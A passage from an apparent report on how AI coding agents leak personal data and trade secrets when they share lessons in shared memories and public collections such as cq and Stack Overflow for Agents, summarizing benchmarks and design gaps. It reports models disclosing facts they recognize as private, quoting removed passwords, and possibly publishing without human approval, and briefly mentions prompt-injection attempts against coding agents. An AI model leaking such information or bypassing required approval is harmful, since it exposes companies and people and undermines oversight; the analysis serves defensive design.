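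| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, full history | 88.3% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 9.6% |

A model that reads everything has the best evidence for answering well, but it can also reveal the most. Filtering by access rules cut GPT-5.4's violation rate from 33.9% to 19.9%, but it also removed passages that people were entitled to see and made the model refuse some legitimate requests. All 42 combinations of model and memory tested in the office setting had access violation rates of at least 15.8%.

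In the medical episodes, indirect questions often got systems to disclose information that direct ones did not. A relative asked whether a patient was the one with the dermatology chart or the one with the chart for a sexually transmitted infection. One system labeled its reply as redacted but confirmed that it was the patient with the infection chart. A contractor at the payments company could likewise ask whether the documented timeout of the risk-scoring service is right, and answering "no" would reveal part of lesson 2.

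The forgetting test covers only what the assistant tells people, so a system can pass while the deleted text is still in its database. That matters because Bo Wang and colleagues, a different group from MIXUA's, showed in February 2025 that outsiders can extract stored records from agents' memories.

### More tasks and more readers

An agent that rarely leaks on any one task can still leak a lot over a month of work. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models the life details of ten invented people, about 147 facts each, and set about 46 writing tasks per person, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. GPT-5 judged which facts belonged in each message from the viewpoints of three types of people, from very private to unconcerned about privacy. The test kept only the judgments on which all three agreed, so it leaves out borderline cases.

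A fact counts as leaked if it appears in even one message where it doesn't belong. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it did every task five times, the figure rose to 25.1%, because it leaked different facts on different tries. If a fact has a probability *p* of leaking into any one message, its probability of leaking into at least one of *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 1%, that is about 33% over 40 messages.

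The models that leaked least also tended to leave out what the recipient needed. GPT-4o leaked 14.8% of the facts over five tries and included only 44% of the necessary ones, while Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1% and included 57.6%. These models are from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but *GATEMEM* found the same trade-off in newer models.

The agents often chose the right subject but the wrong details. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14.3% of those it didn't need. Sharing lessons from coding tasks poses the same difficulty, since a useful warning about timeouts and the name of the service it concerns come from the same few lines. *CI-Work*, the benchmark of company workflows, found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

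Leaks also increased when the researchers added irrelevant facts to a person's memory and kept the number of necessary facts the same. This is a reason to keep the customer's log line out of even the developer's private store, because an agent may draw on that store when it later writes for others.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested how a larger audience affects what an assistant reveals. In 562 invented workplace chats, an assistant speaks for one member of a 20-person team. Its notes mix private facts, such as a health condition, with practical ones, such as a wish to avoid extra work. A colleague then asks, for example, whether that person can take on a project. A good answer uses the practical fact without giving the private reason.

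One experiment compared replies that only the questioner would see with replies to the whole group. In both cases, the assistant was told who should not learn the sensitive facts. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of private replies and 26.7% of group replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 9.9% and 23.5%. Five smaller models leaked more often than either, and four of them leaked more in group replies than in private ones. Without instructions on what to withhold, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of group chats and Gemini in 39.1%. A lesson shared publicly has a far larger audience than a team chat, and the agent can't see who is in that audience.

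The prompt with the strictest instructions reduced GPT-5.5's leaks from 49.0% to 9.3%, but it also reduced the share of useful answers from 82.0% to 65.8%. A prompt that took the model through the privacy question step by step resulted in more leaks than the strictest prompt (12.9%) but also a larger share of useful answers (71.9%). Mireshghallah and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with GPT-5, though letting a Qwen model reason before it wrote reduced leaks with almost no loss of usefulness. Customizing a model can undo such gains. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training for helpfulness can make a model bring up private memories where they don't belong.

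Ruzzetti and colleagues also looked for the cause of the leaks by asking the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats: who was present, who already knew the sensitive fact, whether a particular person should learn it, and whether the whole group should. The small Llama models often lost track of who was present. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, most leaks occurred when the model either answered the question about the group incorrectly or answered every question correctly. In the second case, the model revealed the fact even though it could identify it as private. A company therefore has to test an agent by reading the lessons it writes, not by asking it whether a lesson is safe to publish.

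### What coding agents put in their messages

*Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to writing a public lesson. A small coding agent, with 9 billion parameters, worked locally on 500 repair tasks from GitHub and could ask a stronger model run by another company for help. Like a lesson, its question had to describe the fault well enough to be useful, and everything in the question was sent to the other company.

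The researchers classified file names, paths and identifiers as private if the agent had read them, unless they were standard or public names. They also counted sequences of five tokens (words, symbols or parts of words) copied from the code into the question. In the table, the stronger model is DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | Private names per question | Copied sequences per question | Runs with a question | Tasks solved |
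|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.42 | 8.4 | 4.8% | 24.6% |
| Instruction to describe private things by role | 4.64 | 9.5 | 1.4% | 23.8% |
| Software that replaces the names it recognizes | 0.97 | 6.0 | 4.6% | 25.0% |
| Training to describe private things by role | 1.20 | 5.9 | 7.4% | 37.6% |

The instruction made the agent ask less often, but the questions it did ask were no safer. Jiang and colleagues call this "privacy by silence". If a company told its agents to be careful and then saw fewer leaks in its shared memory, the agents might only be sharing fewer lessons, so the company would need to count the lessons too. On a second benchmark, of command-line tasks, the instruction did make the questions somewhat safer, with private names per question falling from 4.18 to 3.17.

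Replacing private names hid them best but left most of the copied code in place. Training the agent worked about as well on copied code and nearly as well on names. To create the training examples, another model rewrote questions from successful repairs. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it contained fewer private names and the repair still succeeded when rerun with the advice the new wording produced. Most of the improvement in tasks solved came from the training itself, since the trained agent solved 36.2% without outside help.

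The rerun is useful for shared lessons because it tests whether an abstracted text still works. Without it, and with Claude Opus 4.8 as the adviser, private names fell from 2.31 to 1.60 per question, but the share of tasks solved fell from 40.6% to 22.4%. The agent had apparently learned to leave out details that the repair depended on. The payments company could test the general version of lesson 2 the same way, by giving it to an agent that has to repair an old copy of the batch job.

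The counts cover only literal copying. One of the paper's examples of a good rewrite describes a cache key that belongs to a user and collides between customers. The rewrite contains no private names, but an outsider who reads it still learns how the system works and what is wrong with it. The same would be true of a description of the failed redesign.

Agents may also reveal information they were asked to remove when they report the removal. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, describe a user who asked an assistant to take a password out of some code before sharing it. The assistant removed the password but added a comment that quoted it and said it had been removed. The researchers tested six models on 100 writing tasks, a fifth of them issue comments, code review messages and configuration examples. After a user withdrew an item, about half of the outputs mentioned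 the edit, and a reader who saw only the output could work out the item in about 13% of cases. The reader never recovered a withdrawn credential, but recovered 18.7% of withdrawn personal details.

This could easily happen when an agent abstracts a lesson. If a reviewer tells the agent to leave out the fraud-screening supplier, the public entry might end with a note that it no longer mentions that supplier by name. Telling four of the models that the recipient would see the whole reply reduced such remarks from 59.8% of outputs to 36.4%. A filter that deleted sentences about edits worked much better, leaving the withdrawn item recoverable in only 1.3% to 3.1% of outputs. However, the filter relied on the benchmark's list of names for each withdrawn item, and a company would have to supply its own list.

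There is less evidence about how often coding agents leak secrets in ordinary work. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on public GitHub in 2025, but the figure doesn't separate agents' mistakes from people's. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a November survey of AI-assisted programming, reports that the field lacks benchmarks for secret leakage under realistic development conditions. It adds that repository scans miss output that nobody saves.

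A lesson is saved text, so a scanner can read it, but scanners mostly look for secrets as they appear in code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that shared skills can also contain credentials in plain-language instructions or expose them through printed output, and that existing detectors don't cover either case.

### Removing what is confidential

Alternatively, the agent could write freely and a second program could remove sensitive information afterward. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested this approach on 514 texts written by people, 342 of them emails from the energy company Enron. Each text came with a policy, such as keeping investment details confidential, and a list of everything a reader could infer from the text. The study measured how much of the sensitive information a reader could no longer infer after redaction, and how much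 of the other information survived.

Masking words that matched the policy removed between 36% and 52% of the sensitive points, depending on the model. Having a model rewrite the text removed more of them but also lost more harmless content. GPT-5 removed 72.3% of the sensitive points in one pass and kept 48.7% of the harmless ones. GPT-5-mini removed the most sensitive points, 80.9% after two passes, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. These tests used emails, and a short technical lesson may be easier to clean. But a lesson that lost half its harmless content could easily lose the fact that the service is slow only during batch processing.

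In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) come closest to testing whether agents leak trade secrets. They gave agents instruction files containing specialist formulas, thresholds and checks for 75 long tasks in fields such as biology and finance. Other agents studied only the trajectories of that work and gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the advantage that the files themselves would have given. Uploading full trajectories to a shared store, as SkillClaw does, could therefore give away much of a company's know-how even if nobody uploads the document that contains it.

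The researchers next gave a model a list of the protected items and had it rewrite the trajectories. This removed 70.6% of the items, which was enough to eliminate the advantage. But in a test with Claude Opus 4.6, agents that wrote their own instructions from trajectories rewritten without the list still gained 51.6% of the advantage. An agent can hardly protect a secret without being told what it is, so the payments company would have to record somewhere that the failed redesign is confidential.

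Xu and colleagues rewrote trajectories to stop others from benefiting from them, and agents given the rewritten versions did slightly worse than agents given none. But someone who publishes a lesson wants the reader to benefit, and this experiment provides no evidence that rewriting could keep lesson 4 useful while hiding the design.

The instruction files came from public collections, and the agents shared trajectories rather than lessons. No published test appears to measure how often shared lessons reveal trade secrets. Such a test would need companies to say which of their lessons are secret, and people in the same trade to judge what they could learn from the public versions. Real material is also hard to obtain. *TraceLab* (2026) released data on real coding-agent sessions, but to protect users it left out the text of all messages and tool output and kept only counts, times and pseudonyms.

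### How many leaks a company should expect

Suppose the payments company's agents draft 1,000 lessons a month for a public commons, and one draft in ten contains a single confidential point. Both numbers are invented. The expected number of leaks is

*L* = *n* × *s* × *m*,

where *n* is the number of drafts, *s* is the share with something confidential in them and *m* is the share of confidential points that the check misses. Jeon and colleagues found that GPT-5 missed 27.7% in one pass. At that rate, the company should expect 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.277, or about 28 leaks a month.

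GPT-5 still missed 22.9% after going over its own output again. If two checks each had a miss rate of 27.7% and were independent, both would miss the same point only about 8% of the time (0.277 × 0.277 = 7.7%).

| Check | Confidential points missed | Leaks per month | Leaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one pass | 27.7% | 28 | 332 |
| GPT-5, second pass over its own output | 22.9% | 23 | 275 |
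| Two independent checks (calculated) | 7.7% | 8 | 92 |

The second pass caught only about one in six of the points that the first had missed. A model that didn't recognize a detail as confidential the first time has little reason to do so the second time. GPT-5-mini caught nearly half of its earlier misses, but it also removed much more of the harmless content. A more independent check, one that fails for different reasons, could be a person who knows the company's plans or a rule enforced outside the model that blocks any entry naming an internal service.

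The estimate is low in some respects. If a draft contained three confidential points and the check missed each with a probability of 27.7%, at least one would get through 62% of the time. The formula also treats each lesson separately, so it would not count the leak from the four harmless-looking entries that together pointed to a launch in Brazil. When several agents write, abstract and merge a lesson in turn, each can add a small leak. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) shows that limiting what each agent in such a chain reveals does not guarantee the same limit for the whole chain.

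To expect no more than one leak a year, the company could miss at most one in 1,200 confidential points, or 0.08%. Two independent checks could achieve that if each missed no more than 2.9% of them, but no method in *RedacBench* came close to that rate.

The company may find it easier to reduce *s*, the share of drafts that contain anything confidential. It could let agents publish only faults they have reproduced in fresh code, so that the writer of the public entry never needs to see the company's files. If this reduced the share from 10% to 1%, a single check as weak as GPT-5's would let through about 3 leaks a month instead of 28.

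## Shared memories and public collections now in use

Shared memories that companies can install today rely mainly on written instructions to the agent and on a person approving each entry. Mozilla.ai's cq and Stack Overflow for Agents both aim to collect lessons from agents everywhere, but as of late November 2026 only Stack Overflow for Agents accepts them from the public.

### cq's stores and the paths between them

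Wilson's design for cq has a local store on the developer's machine, an organization store for colleagues' agents and a global commons for everyone. On the enterprise path, a lesson goes from the local store to the organization's, where internal reviewers remove company details, and then to the commons. On the individual path, it goes straight from the local store to the commons. Both paths end with human review, and nobody may review their own submission.

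An automatic filter is supposed to be the main defense against publishing personal data. Wilson argues that regulators don't trust people to recognize personal data when they review a lot of material quickly, so reviewers should concentrate on accuracy and usefulness. But a reviewer can judge only whether an entry looks right, because nobody can recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. At the payments company, the filter could stop the customer's name and account number. It wouldn't stop the timeout or the failed redesign, which contain no personal data, so the reviewers and a later check for infrastructure details would have to catch those.

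In *cq*, a March 2026 review of the project's code, the developer zby found that no filter ran when an agent proposed a lesson. The code did include human review, and agents could retrieve only approved entries from a team's store. In November, cq's *Architecture* still showed the filter running before storage. A company could test whether the filter works by proposing a lesson that contains a made-up customer name.

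Mozilla.ai has since opened a hosted service, which it announced in *cq exchange*. Users sign in with a GitHub or Google account and get a private space for their own lessons, which their agents can search from any machine. Their agents can also search the global commons, but only Mozilla.ai can add to it. In late November, cq's *Introduction* still listed public nominations and shared spaces for organizations as planned features. A company that wants a team store has to run its own server.

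A lesson can leave the developer's machine even though the public path is closed. According to *Architecture*, local data stays on the machine unless someone promotes it. But *Introduction* explains that if the developer has configured a remote store, the plugin sends local lessons there each time it starts. Human reviewers then decide only whether other agents can retrieve them. If a lesson contained the customer's account number, the number would reach the server before any reviewer saw it.

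The developer may be able to stop the lesson earlier. The May 2026 version of *cq Skill*, the instructions that cq gives to agents, tells them to show the user a draft and store it only with approval. Its step-by-step procedure is less clear, because it has the agent propose a lesson immediately and then continue the task. *Quickstart* advises new users to choose "Yes, and don't ask again" when their coding agent first asks to run a cq command, in this case a harmless status command. A developer who gave the same answer for proposals would also turn off the coding tool's own permission prompt for them.

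Mozilla.ai added another check, called VIBE, described in *First Line of Defense for cq*. Before a lesson enters the store, the agent looks for secrets, possible harm to other projects, bias and untested conditions. If it finds something serious, such as a password or the name of an internal service, it writes a cleaned version. The developer sees both versions and can store either one, so a hurried developer can still store the password.

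Mozilla.ai warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated decision over one's own judgment, and admits that people under deadline pressure may approve entries without reading them. It gives the example of a lesson about a database timeout that includes the address of an internal test server and details of how a login service handles retries. Mozilla.ai wants developers to judge such cases themselves, although in cq the agent does the first sorting.

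### What the timeout lesson loses in public

In Wilson's scenario, 12 agents on four teams had confirmed the 15-second timeout before a team lead proposed publishing it. The public version is true to the original in outline but much less useful:

| | Company version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The risk-scoring service needs 15 seconds, not the documented 5, during batch processing. | Internal services may need three times their documented timeout during peak batch processing. |
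| Useful to | Agents whose task calls this service | Agents whose task calls any slow internal service |
| What the agent can do | Set the timeout | Test its own service, then choose a timeout |
| Evidence | 12 agents that used this service | The same 12 agents, none of which used the reader's service |

Suppose that, without help, someone repairing the batch job needs 20 minutes to suspect the timeout and another 40 to find a value that works. The company version could save nearly the whole hour, while the public version could save at most the first 20 minutes. These times are invented, but readers of the public version will always have to test values themselves.

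The ratio in the public version could also mislead, because it comes from one service and nothing suggests that others slow down by the same factor. An agent that treated it as a rule would raise a 30-second timeout to 90, and a job that had really stopped would waste an extra minute on every call. *cq Skill* lists generalizing from a single observation as a concern that the agent should raise with the user. A more accurate public version would leave out the ratio and advise measuring a service under batch load. This would reveal even less about the company, but most experienced engineers already know that advice.

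A general lesson is also harder to find. In the version of cq that zby examined, the server ranked entries by

score = *c* × (0.7*J* + 0.15*L* + 0.15*F*).

Here *c* is the entry's confidence, *J* is the number of subject tags shared by the search and the entry divided by the number of different tags in both, and *L* and *F* are matches of programming language and framework. Suppose the company's entry has the tags "risk-scoring," "timeout" and "batch," and a colleague's agent searches for "risk-scoring" and "timeout." Then *J* is 2/3. The public entry has "microservices" in place of "risk-scoring," and a stranger's agent searches for "fraud-check" and "timeout," so *J* is 1/4. If both entries have a new entry's confidence of 0.5 and nothing else matches, the company's entry scores 0.23 and the public one scores 0.09. The public entry also competes with entries from every other company.

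Cleaning removes almost nothing from the lesson about the fault in the public library, because the library's name and version are already public. It may remove everything useful from the lesson about the failed redesign, since without the database and the structure of the job, all that remains is that some batch jobs are hard to redesign. *cq Skill* has a sensible rule that the agent should drop a lesson if nothing coherent is left after cleaning, and not invent content to fill the gap.

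Wilson also describes a better way to generalize, by merging lessons from several companies. In the example, three companies each learn something about webhooks, the messages a payment provider sends when an event such as a payment occurs. One finds that the provider resends messages after a timeout, another receives the same message three times during an outage, and a third learns to record message IDs. A reviewer combines these into advice to record each ID and reject duplicates. The merged lesson is still specific enough to act on and is based on three companies' experience.

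Merging also makes it harder to trace the lesson to one company. But in Wilson's design, each contributor sees which other nominations went into the merged entry. Showing contributors the original wording could reveal one competitor's systems to another, so the host should show them only the merged text and the number of sources.

### An employee on the individual path

The developer at the payments company could connect the company's coding agent to cq exchange through a personal GitHub account. *Architecture* reserves the individual path for people who aren't working in an enterprise context, but signing in with GitHub shows who owns the account and doesn't show whose code the agent is reading.

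Wilson justifies a lighter review on this path by assuming that individuals don't handle a company's personal data or proprietary information, but this developer handles both. The only reviewers who know that the company is planning to enter Brazil, or that a particular service name is internal, would never see the lesson. The public reviewers would see a plausible entry from someone who appeared to be working alone.

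The developer would also have to accept cq's contributor agreement. According to Wilson, contributors declare that their lessons are their own work and contain no proprietary information from third parties. An employee may not be able to declare this truthfully about lessons learned on an employer's system. If the declaration is wrong, the company can discipline the developer, but the lesson is still public.

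Nobody can make this mistake through cq yet, because the individual path isn't open. The private space already creates a smaller version of the problem. It stores lessons about the company's systems on Mozilla.ai's servers, under an account that the company doesn't control, so a developer who leaves the company takes the lessons along.

Before it opens the public path, Mozilla.ai could ask contributors whether they learned the lesson on an employer's or client's code, and send those who answer yes to the enterprise path. Some people would lie, but the question would help those who hadn't thought about it. An employer can run its own cq server now and configure its agents to use it.

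### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow opened its collection on June 10, 2026, as a beta. Stack Overflow's announcement describes three types of post:

- **Question:** an unsolved problem, with what the agent has tried and where it is stuck.
- **TIL ("today I learned"):** the story of a fix, including what was broken, what the agent tried, what worked and why.
- **Blueprint:** a design that works for many similar systems, with its limits and tradeoffs.

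The fault in the public library would make a good TIL, but a TIL is meant to include the whole debugging story, and that is where an agent is most likely to include details of the company's code. cq's entries are shorter, with a summary, an explanation and a recommended action. Questions carry a different risk because they describe a problem the company still has. If the payments company's agent asked why the company's fraud checks fail under load, it would reveal a weakness that nobody had fixed.

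InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that a person must approve every post and that agents have no direct write access. Stack Overflow itself describes a weaker safeguard, an instruction in the skill file for agents to show the draft to their human before publishing. Agents create posts through an API with their own credentials, so an agent that ignored or misread the instruction could publish without approval unless the server also checks for it.

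The launch version of Stack Overflow's skill file tells agents to skip "private project details that cannot be safely generalized." The agent has to decide what is safe, and the agents in the experiments often got this wrong. The same passage gives other reasons not to post, such as an obvious syntax question, but doesn't mention objections from an employer or client. The site also has a code of conduct that covers agents' behavior and the responsibilities of the people who run them. However, for routine contributions, the skill file refers agents to the guidelines for each type of post, so an agent could post for months without opening the code of conduct.

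The site has since added a fourth type of post, the Playbook, which gives an agent a procedure to follow, and has made its trust scores more detailed. In the later skill file from Stack Overflow (2026), a negative score indicates evidence of risk, and a post needs at least 60 points to count as trusted. Agents can see the votes and test reports behind a score and filter their searches by it. These changes help readers avoid bad advice but don't make a post less likely to reveal a secret, since a true account of the failed redesign could score very well.

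It is hard to tell how many people use the site. The agent skills directory skills.sh had counted 497 installations of the skill file, but agents can also get the file directly from Stack Overflow, and an agent that has installed it may never post anything.

### What a search reveals

An agent can also reveal a company's plans by searching. *cq Skill* has agents search before almost every task, on the grounds that a search takes little effort and missing a known problem wastes a lot of it. In an example in *Architecture*, a developer asks for a payment integration. The agent finds nothing in the local store, so it sends the tags "api," "payments" and "stripe" to the remote one.

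The payments company might hold back its June lesson about Brazilian instant payments until the launch. But if its agents had been searching a public store for "brazil" and "instant-payments" since February, the store's operator could have learned of the plan months before the lesson was written.

The agent also sends far more searches than lessons, and nobody approves the searches, even if a person approves each lesson. If 50 developers each start four tasks a day and the agent searches once per task, the company sends 4,000 searches in a month of 20 working days.

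The operator can link these searches to a company in several ways. Searching cq doesn't require a key, but the searcher's network address may identify a large company. Agents on Stack Overflow have to sign in and start a session, according to developer goncalovelosa's article about the launch, *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*. They then report whether a fix worked as written, worked with changes or failed. Each report shows the operator that the account had the problem, and a detailed report may describe the system where it occurred.

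A company can reduce the risk by allowing only the names of public products in searches and running the same filter on searches as on lessons. Downloading the whole collection would be safer, because the agent could search the copy without contacting the operator. Wilson suggests mirrors and regular public snapshots for cq's commons, though mainly to keep it available and its governance open. A weekly copy would miss a warning about a library released yesterday, so the company might still allow live searches for a few widely used libraries.

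### Memories built into coding products

Most developers are more likely to encounter shared memory in the coding agent they already use. GitHub introduced Copilot Memory as a preview in January, and business customers could use it only if an administrator turned it on. Claude Code's automatic notes don't need an administrator to turn them on, but they stay on one machine.

Cursor's first memory feature, released in June 2025, limited each memory to one user and one project. In 2025, Cognition's coding agent, Devin, shared its Knowledge entries with all of an organization's sessions by default, and it suggested new entries for users to accept. Both products may have changed since.

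goncalovelosa criticizes vendors' memories as silos that agents from other companies can't read. For a company with secrets, that is partly an advantage, because the lessons stay within one vendor's systems and under one contract. It also means that a company that switches vendors may lose what its agents have learned.

The simplest shared memory is an instruction file that developers keep in the repository with the code, which needs no special feature. Claude Code and many other agents read these files and can add lessons to them. Anyone who can read the repository can then read the lessons, which works well until the audience changes. If the payments company later releases one of its projects as open source, it may also publish every lesson in the file, including deleted ones, because the repository keeps old versions.

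### A project where agents must share

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects including Kubernetes, uses such files for its contributor website. CNCF's *Skill Improvement Mandate* requires every agent session to produce both the requested work and a lesson for future agents. The agent must submit both in the same pull request, a set of proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting. CNCF's *Agent skills* describes the instructions as specific to the website's repository, so they are not a rule for all the foundation's projects.

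The mandate's examples are small, concrete lessons, such as that a certain form of web address breaks the site's build or that a blog post's author must first appear in a particular file. Agents should not record obvious commands, temporary conditions or notes that matter for only one task. If a new lesson contradicts an old one, the agent must correct the old entry instead of adding a second.

Compulsory sharing is reasonable here because the lessons are about a public project and go to people who can already read its code. Contributors know their work is public, and a maintainer can check the lesson and the code together. None of these conditions holds for the payments company's batch job.

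The rule still has two gaps. Its five-item checklist includes whether the agent discovered anything, and the agent must finish any item it can't check off. If the rule is read literally, an agent that corrected a typo and learned nothing could never complete its task, so it might invent a lesson. The checklist also has no item about confidentiality. An engineer at the payments company might contribute to the website while the agent has access to the company's network settings, and a lesson about a failed build could include those settings. Accepting "nothing learned" as an answer and limiting lessons to what the agent found in the public repository could close both gaps.

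Apache Magpie, a guide to writing agent skills for open-source maintainers, gives more cautious guidance on anything an agent sends out. The agent must show the user a draft of every comment or other outside action and get confirmation before acting. The guide also warns about private material, such as an email to a security list that names the person who reported a flaw. A project can follow both approaches by requiring a lesson from each session and having the contributor read it before the agent opens the pull request.

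### Credit that gives away the client

Contributors may want credit for lessons that took days to learn, and readers want to know whom to trust. But if the developer is a freelancer whose public profile names the payments company as their only current client, readers can trace every lesson the developer signs to the company.

Stack Overflow links each agent to a person's account so that people are responsible for what their agents post. The sample profile in its announcement shows both the agent's name, JonnyFive, and the name of the person who registered it, chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar. An invented agent name therefore doesn't hide the person's identity unless their account also uses a pseudonym.

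cq's later sample record replaces the proposer's user number with a decentralized identifier, a code that people can prove is theirs without relying on a central registry. The record still includes the approver's work email address. cq has a good reason to know which organizations contributors belong to, because it gives more weight to three confirmations from three organizations than to 800 from two. But readers need only the number of organizations, not their names.

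A pseudonym may not be enough either. Take the four lessons that together suggested the payments company's move into Brazil, and suppose that its fraud-screening supplier has 400 customers. If one in 20 of them is replacing the database named in the May lesson, and one in 20 is adding Brazilian payments, then about one customer fits both descriptions:

400 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1.

The figures are invented and hold only if the two projects are unrelated. If all four lessons carry the same pseudonym, a competitor that knows the market could identify the company without seeing its name. Separate pseudonyms for each lesson would keep the competitor from telling that they came from one source, and the March lesson alone leaves 400 candidates.

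A contributor who uses a new pseudonym each time can't build a public reputation. The host could solve this by privately linking the pseudonyms to one account and showing only a rough trust level beside each lesson, because an exact score might reveal which lessons came from the same person. The host would need to protect its private list, since a breach or a court order could expose every contributor at once.

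Most reports of faults in public libraries don't need this much care, and a developer can sign them as usual if their employer agrees. For general lessons about internal systems, a new pseudonym for each entry seems better. The employer can still credit the developer internally. Agents may get credit too, as in the sample change in CNCF's mandate, which lists Copilot as a co-author.

### Licenses and withdrawal

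cq treats lessons differently from software. As *Contributing* explains, people contribute code under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license, but lessons fall under the contributor agreement. In Wilson's outline, contributors let others use their lessons permanently and without payment. They can withdraw a lesson from an organization's store but not from the global commons.

This protects readers and merged entries that depend on a lesson. It also makes a lesson hardest to withdraw when it has the largest audience. A developer who had no right to publish the failed redesign probably couldn't license it on the company's behalf either, so the company could still demand its removal, but cq would need a way to remove it. *cq Skill* lets an agent flag an entry as outdated, incorrect or a duplicate, and none of these fits an accurate but confidential entry.

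The planned storage could make removal harder still. *Architecture* proposes that the global commons identify entries by their content, which prevents anyone from changing them unnoticed, and keep them on many independent servers. It also describes deleting unused lessons but keeping the record of where they came from. If that record included the approver's work address, it could still identify the company after the lesson was deleted. Mozilla.ai could add "confidential" as a reason for flagging an entry and hide entries flagged this way until a person reviewed them. A time limit would prevent competitors from using the flag to keep useful lessons hidden.

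Contributions to Stack Overflow's original site carry a Creative Commons license, which lets anyone reuse them with credit. Posts on its new site do not, goncalovelosa reports, and users objected to this in the site's discussion forum. Without such a license, companies may not be free to download the collection and search it privately, or to take a copy elsewhere if Stack Overflow changes its terms.

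Stack Overflow is promoting the new collection to AI labs, which also limits how fully a post can be withdrawn, because deleting it would not remove it from a model already trained on it. When goncalovelosa wrote, the company hadn't announced how it would make money from the site, but selling such data was one possibility.

Earlier contributors have had little success withdrawing consent. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* (2024) reported on protests by Stack Overflow users, whose contributions were "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to the company under its terms. Stack Overflow's CEO, Prashanth Chandrasekar, called the protesters' behavior unacceptable and put their number in the low hundreds. If similar terms apply to agents' posts, the approval screen should warn developers of them before they publish.

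### How the systems compare

The table covers each system as its documents describe it, and the row for cq's public commons describes a plan.

| System | Who can read a lesson | Who decides to share it | Credit | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's automatic notes | The user's own agent, on one machine | The agent, by default | None needed | The user can delete them. |
| Copilot's repository facts | Users of Copilot Memory in that repository | The agent, once the feature is on | Links to the code behind the fact | Repository owners can delete them. |
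| cq on a company's server | The company's agents | The agent proposes and a reviewer approves. | Proposer and approver | The contributor can withdraw a lesson. |
| cq exchange, private space | The user's own agents | The agent proposes and the user approves. | None needed | The user controls the entries. |
| cq's global commons (planned for outsiders) | Everyone | The contributor nominates and a reviewer approves. | An identifier for the proposer, plus the approval history | The contributor can't withdraw the license. |
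| Stack Overflow for Agents | Agents and people who use the site | The agent drafts and its instructions require the user's review. | The agent and the person who registered it | Copies and trained models may remain. |
| CNCF's contributor website | Everyone | The project requires a lesson and maintainers review it. | The authors of the change | Maintainers can remove it, but old versions remain. |

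## What developers say and what has gone wrong

In most current systems, the developer makes the final decision about what an agent stores or publishes. Little is known about how developers would make that decision. The closest evidence is their public debate over whether they may use AI coding tools at all on work covered by a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Several incidents since early 2026 show how private material leaks, sometimes because an agent posted it.

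### What developers treat as confidential

For a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, *AI-Assisted Coding, NDAs, and Confidentiality Boundaries*, Nasrollahi (2026) ran 75 searches on six sites for discussions between January 2022 and March 2026. A keyword filter kept 1,457 responses. A stricter filter kept 237 responses that themselves mentioned something like client code, retention or company policy and came from threads about AI tools and confidentiality. A language model, GPT-5.4, labeled each response from a fixed list. Nasrollahi then removed 120 responses that addressed neither of the thesis's questions and 4 with uncertain labels, leaving 113 responses from 43 threads.

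The table gives the most frequent labels. Most topics allowed several labels for one response, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

| Topic | Share of the 113 responses |
|---|---|
| Confidential material | Credentials 31.9%, repositories or codebases 26.5%, source code 26.5%, customer data 24.8%, prompts 14.2% |
| Risk | Access by the AI vendor 69.9%, company policy or compliance 58.4%, exposed credentials 30.1%, customer privacy 25.7%, retention or training 24.8% |
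| Whether use is acceptable | Only with controls 67.3%, generally yes 15.0%, unclear 8.8%, no 7.1%, depends on company policy 1.8% |
| Safeguard | None named 40.7%, approval or security review 33.6%, a local model 20.4%, a privacy mode 9.7%, avoiding the tool 8.8% |

Vendor access came up almost three times as often as retention or training. A promise not to train on a company's code therefore doesn't address the more common worry, that an outsider can see the code at all. People who worry about one vendor under contract would presumably worry more about a public collection. But the thesis didn't cover shared lessons, and a developer who would never upload a client's repository might happily report a fault in a public library.

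Four in ten responses named no safeguard. Among the rest, the most common safeguard was approval or a security review, so many of these developers seem to expect someone else in the company to take part in the decision. A system that asks only the developer would not meet that expectation.

These counts come from online posts, not a survey. Of the 113 responses, 76 are from the technology forum Hacker News, 29 from discussion boards such as those for Cursor and OpenAI users, and 8 from GitHub issues. One person may have written several. The searches and filters also favored people who were already worried, since developers who paste code without worrying have no reason to start a thread about it. In a looser selection of 229 responses, the share that generally accepted AI tools was 23.1% instead of 15.0%, though "only with controls" was still the largest group. The formal manual check of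 the model's labels covered only 18 of the last 117 responses.

No representative survey appears to have asked developers whether an agent may share what it learned on their tasks. A general question about privacy would probably get a worried answer even from people who would readily publish lesson 1. It would be better to describe particular lessons, such as the library fault and the failed redesign, and ask separately about sharing them with colleagues, the vendor and the public. Employers should get the same questions, because they may disagree with their developers.

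### Six incidents and their causes

Private material can leak when a person pastes it somewhere, someone misconfigures a system, or an agent posts it. Attacks are a separate problem. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) found 43 attempts to hijack other people's agents through text hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests.

| Incident | What became visible | Cause | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
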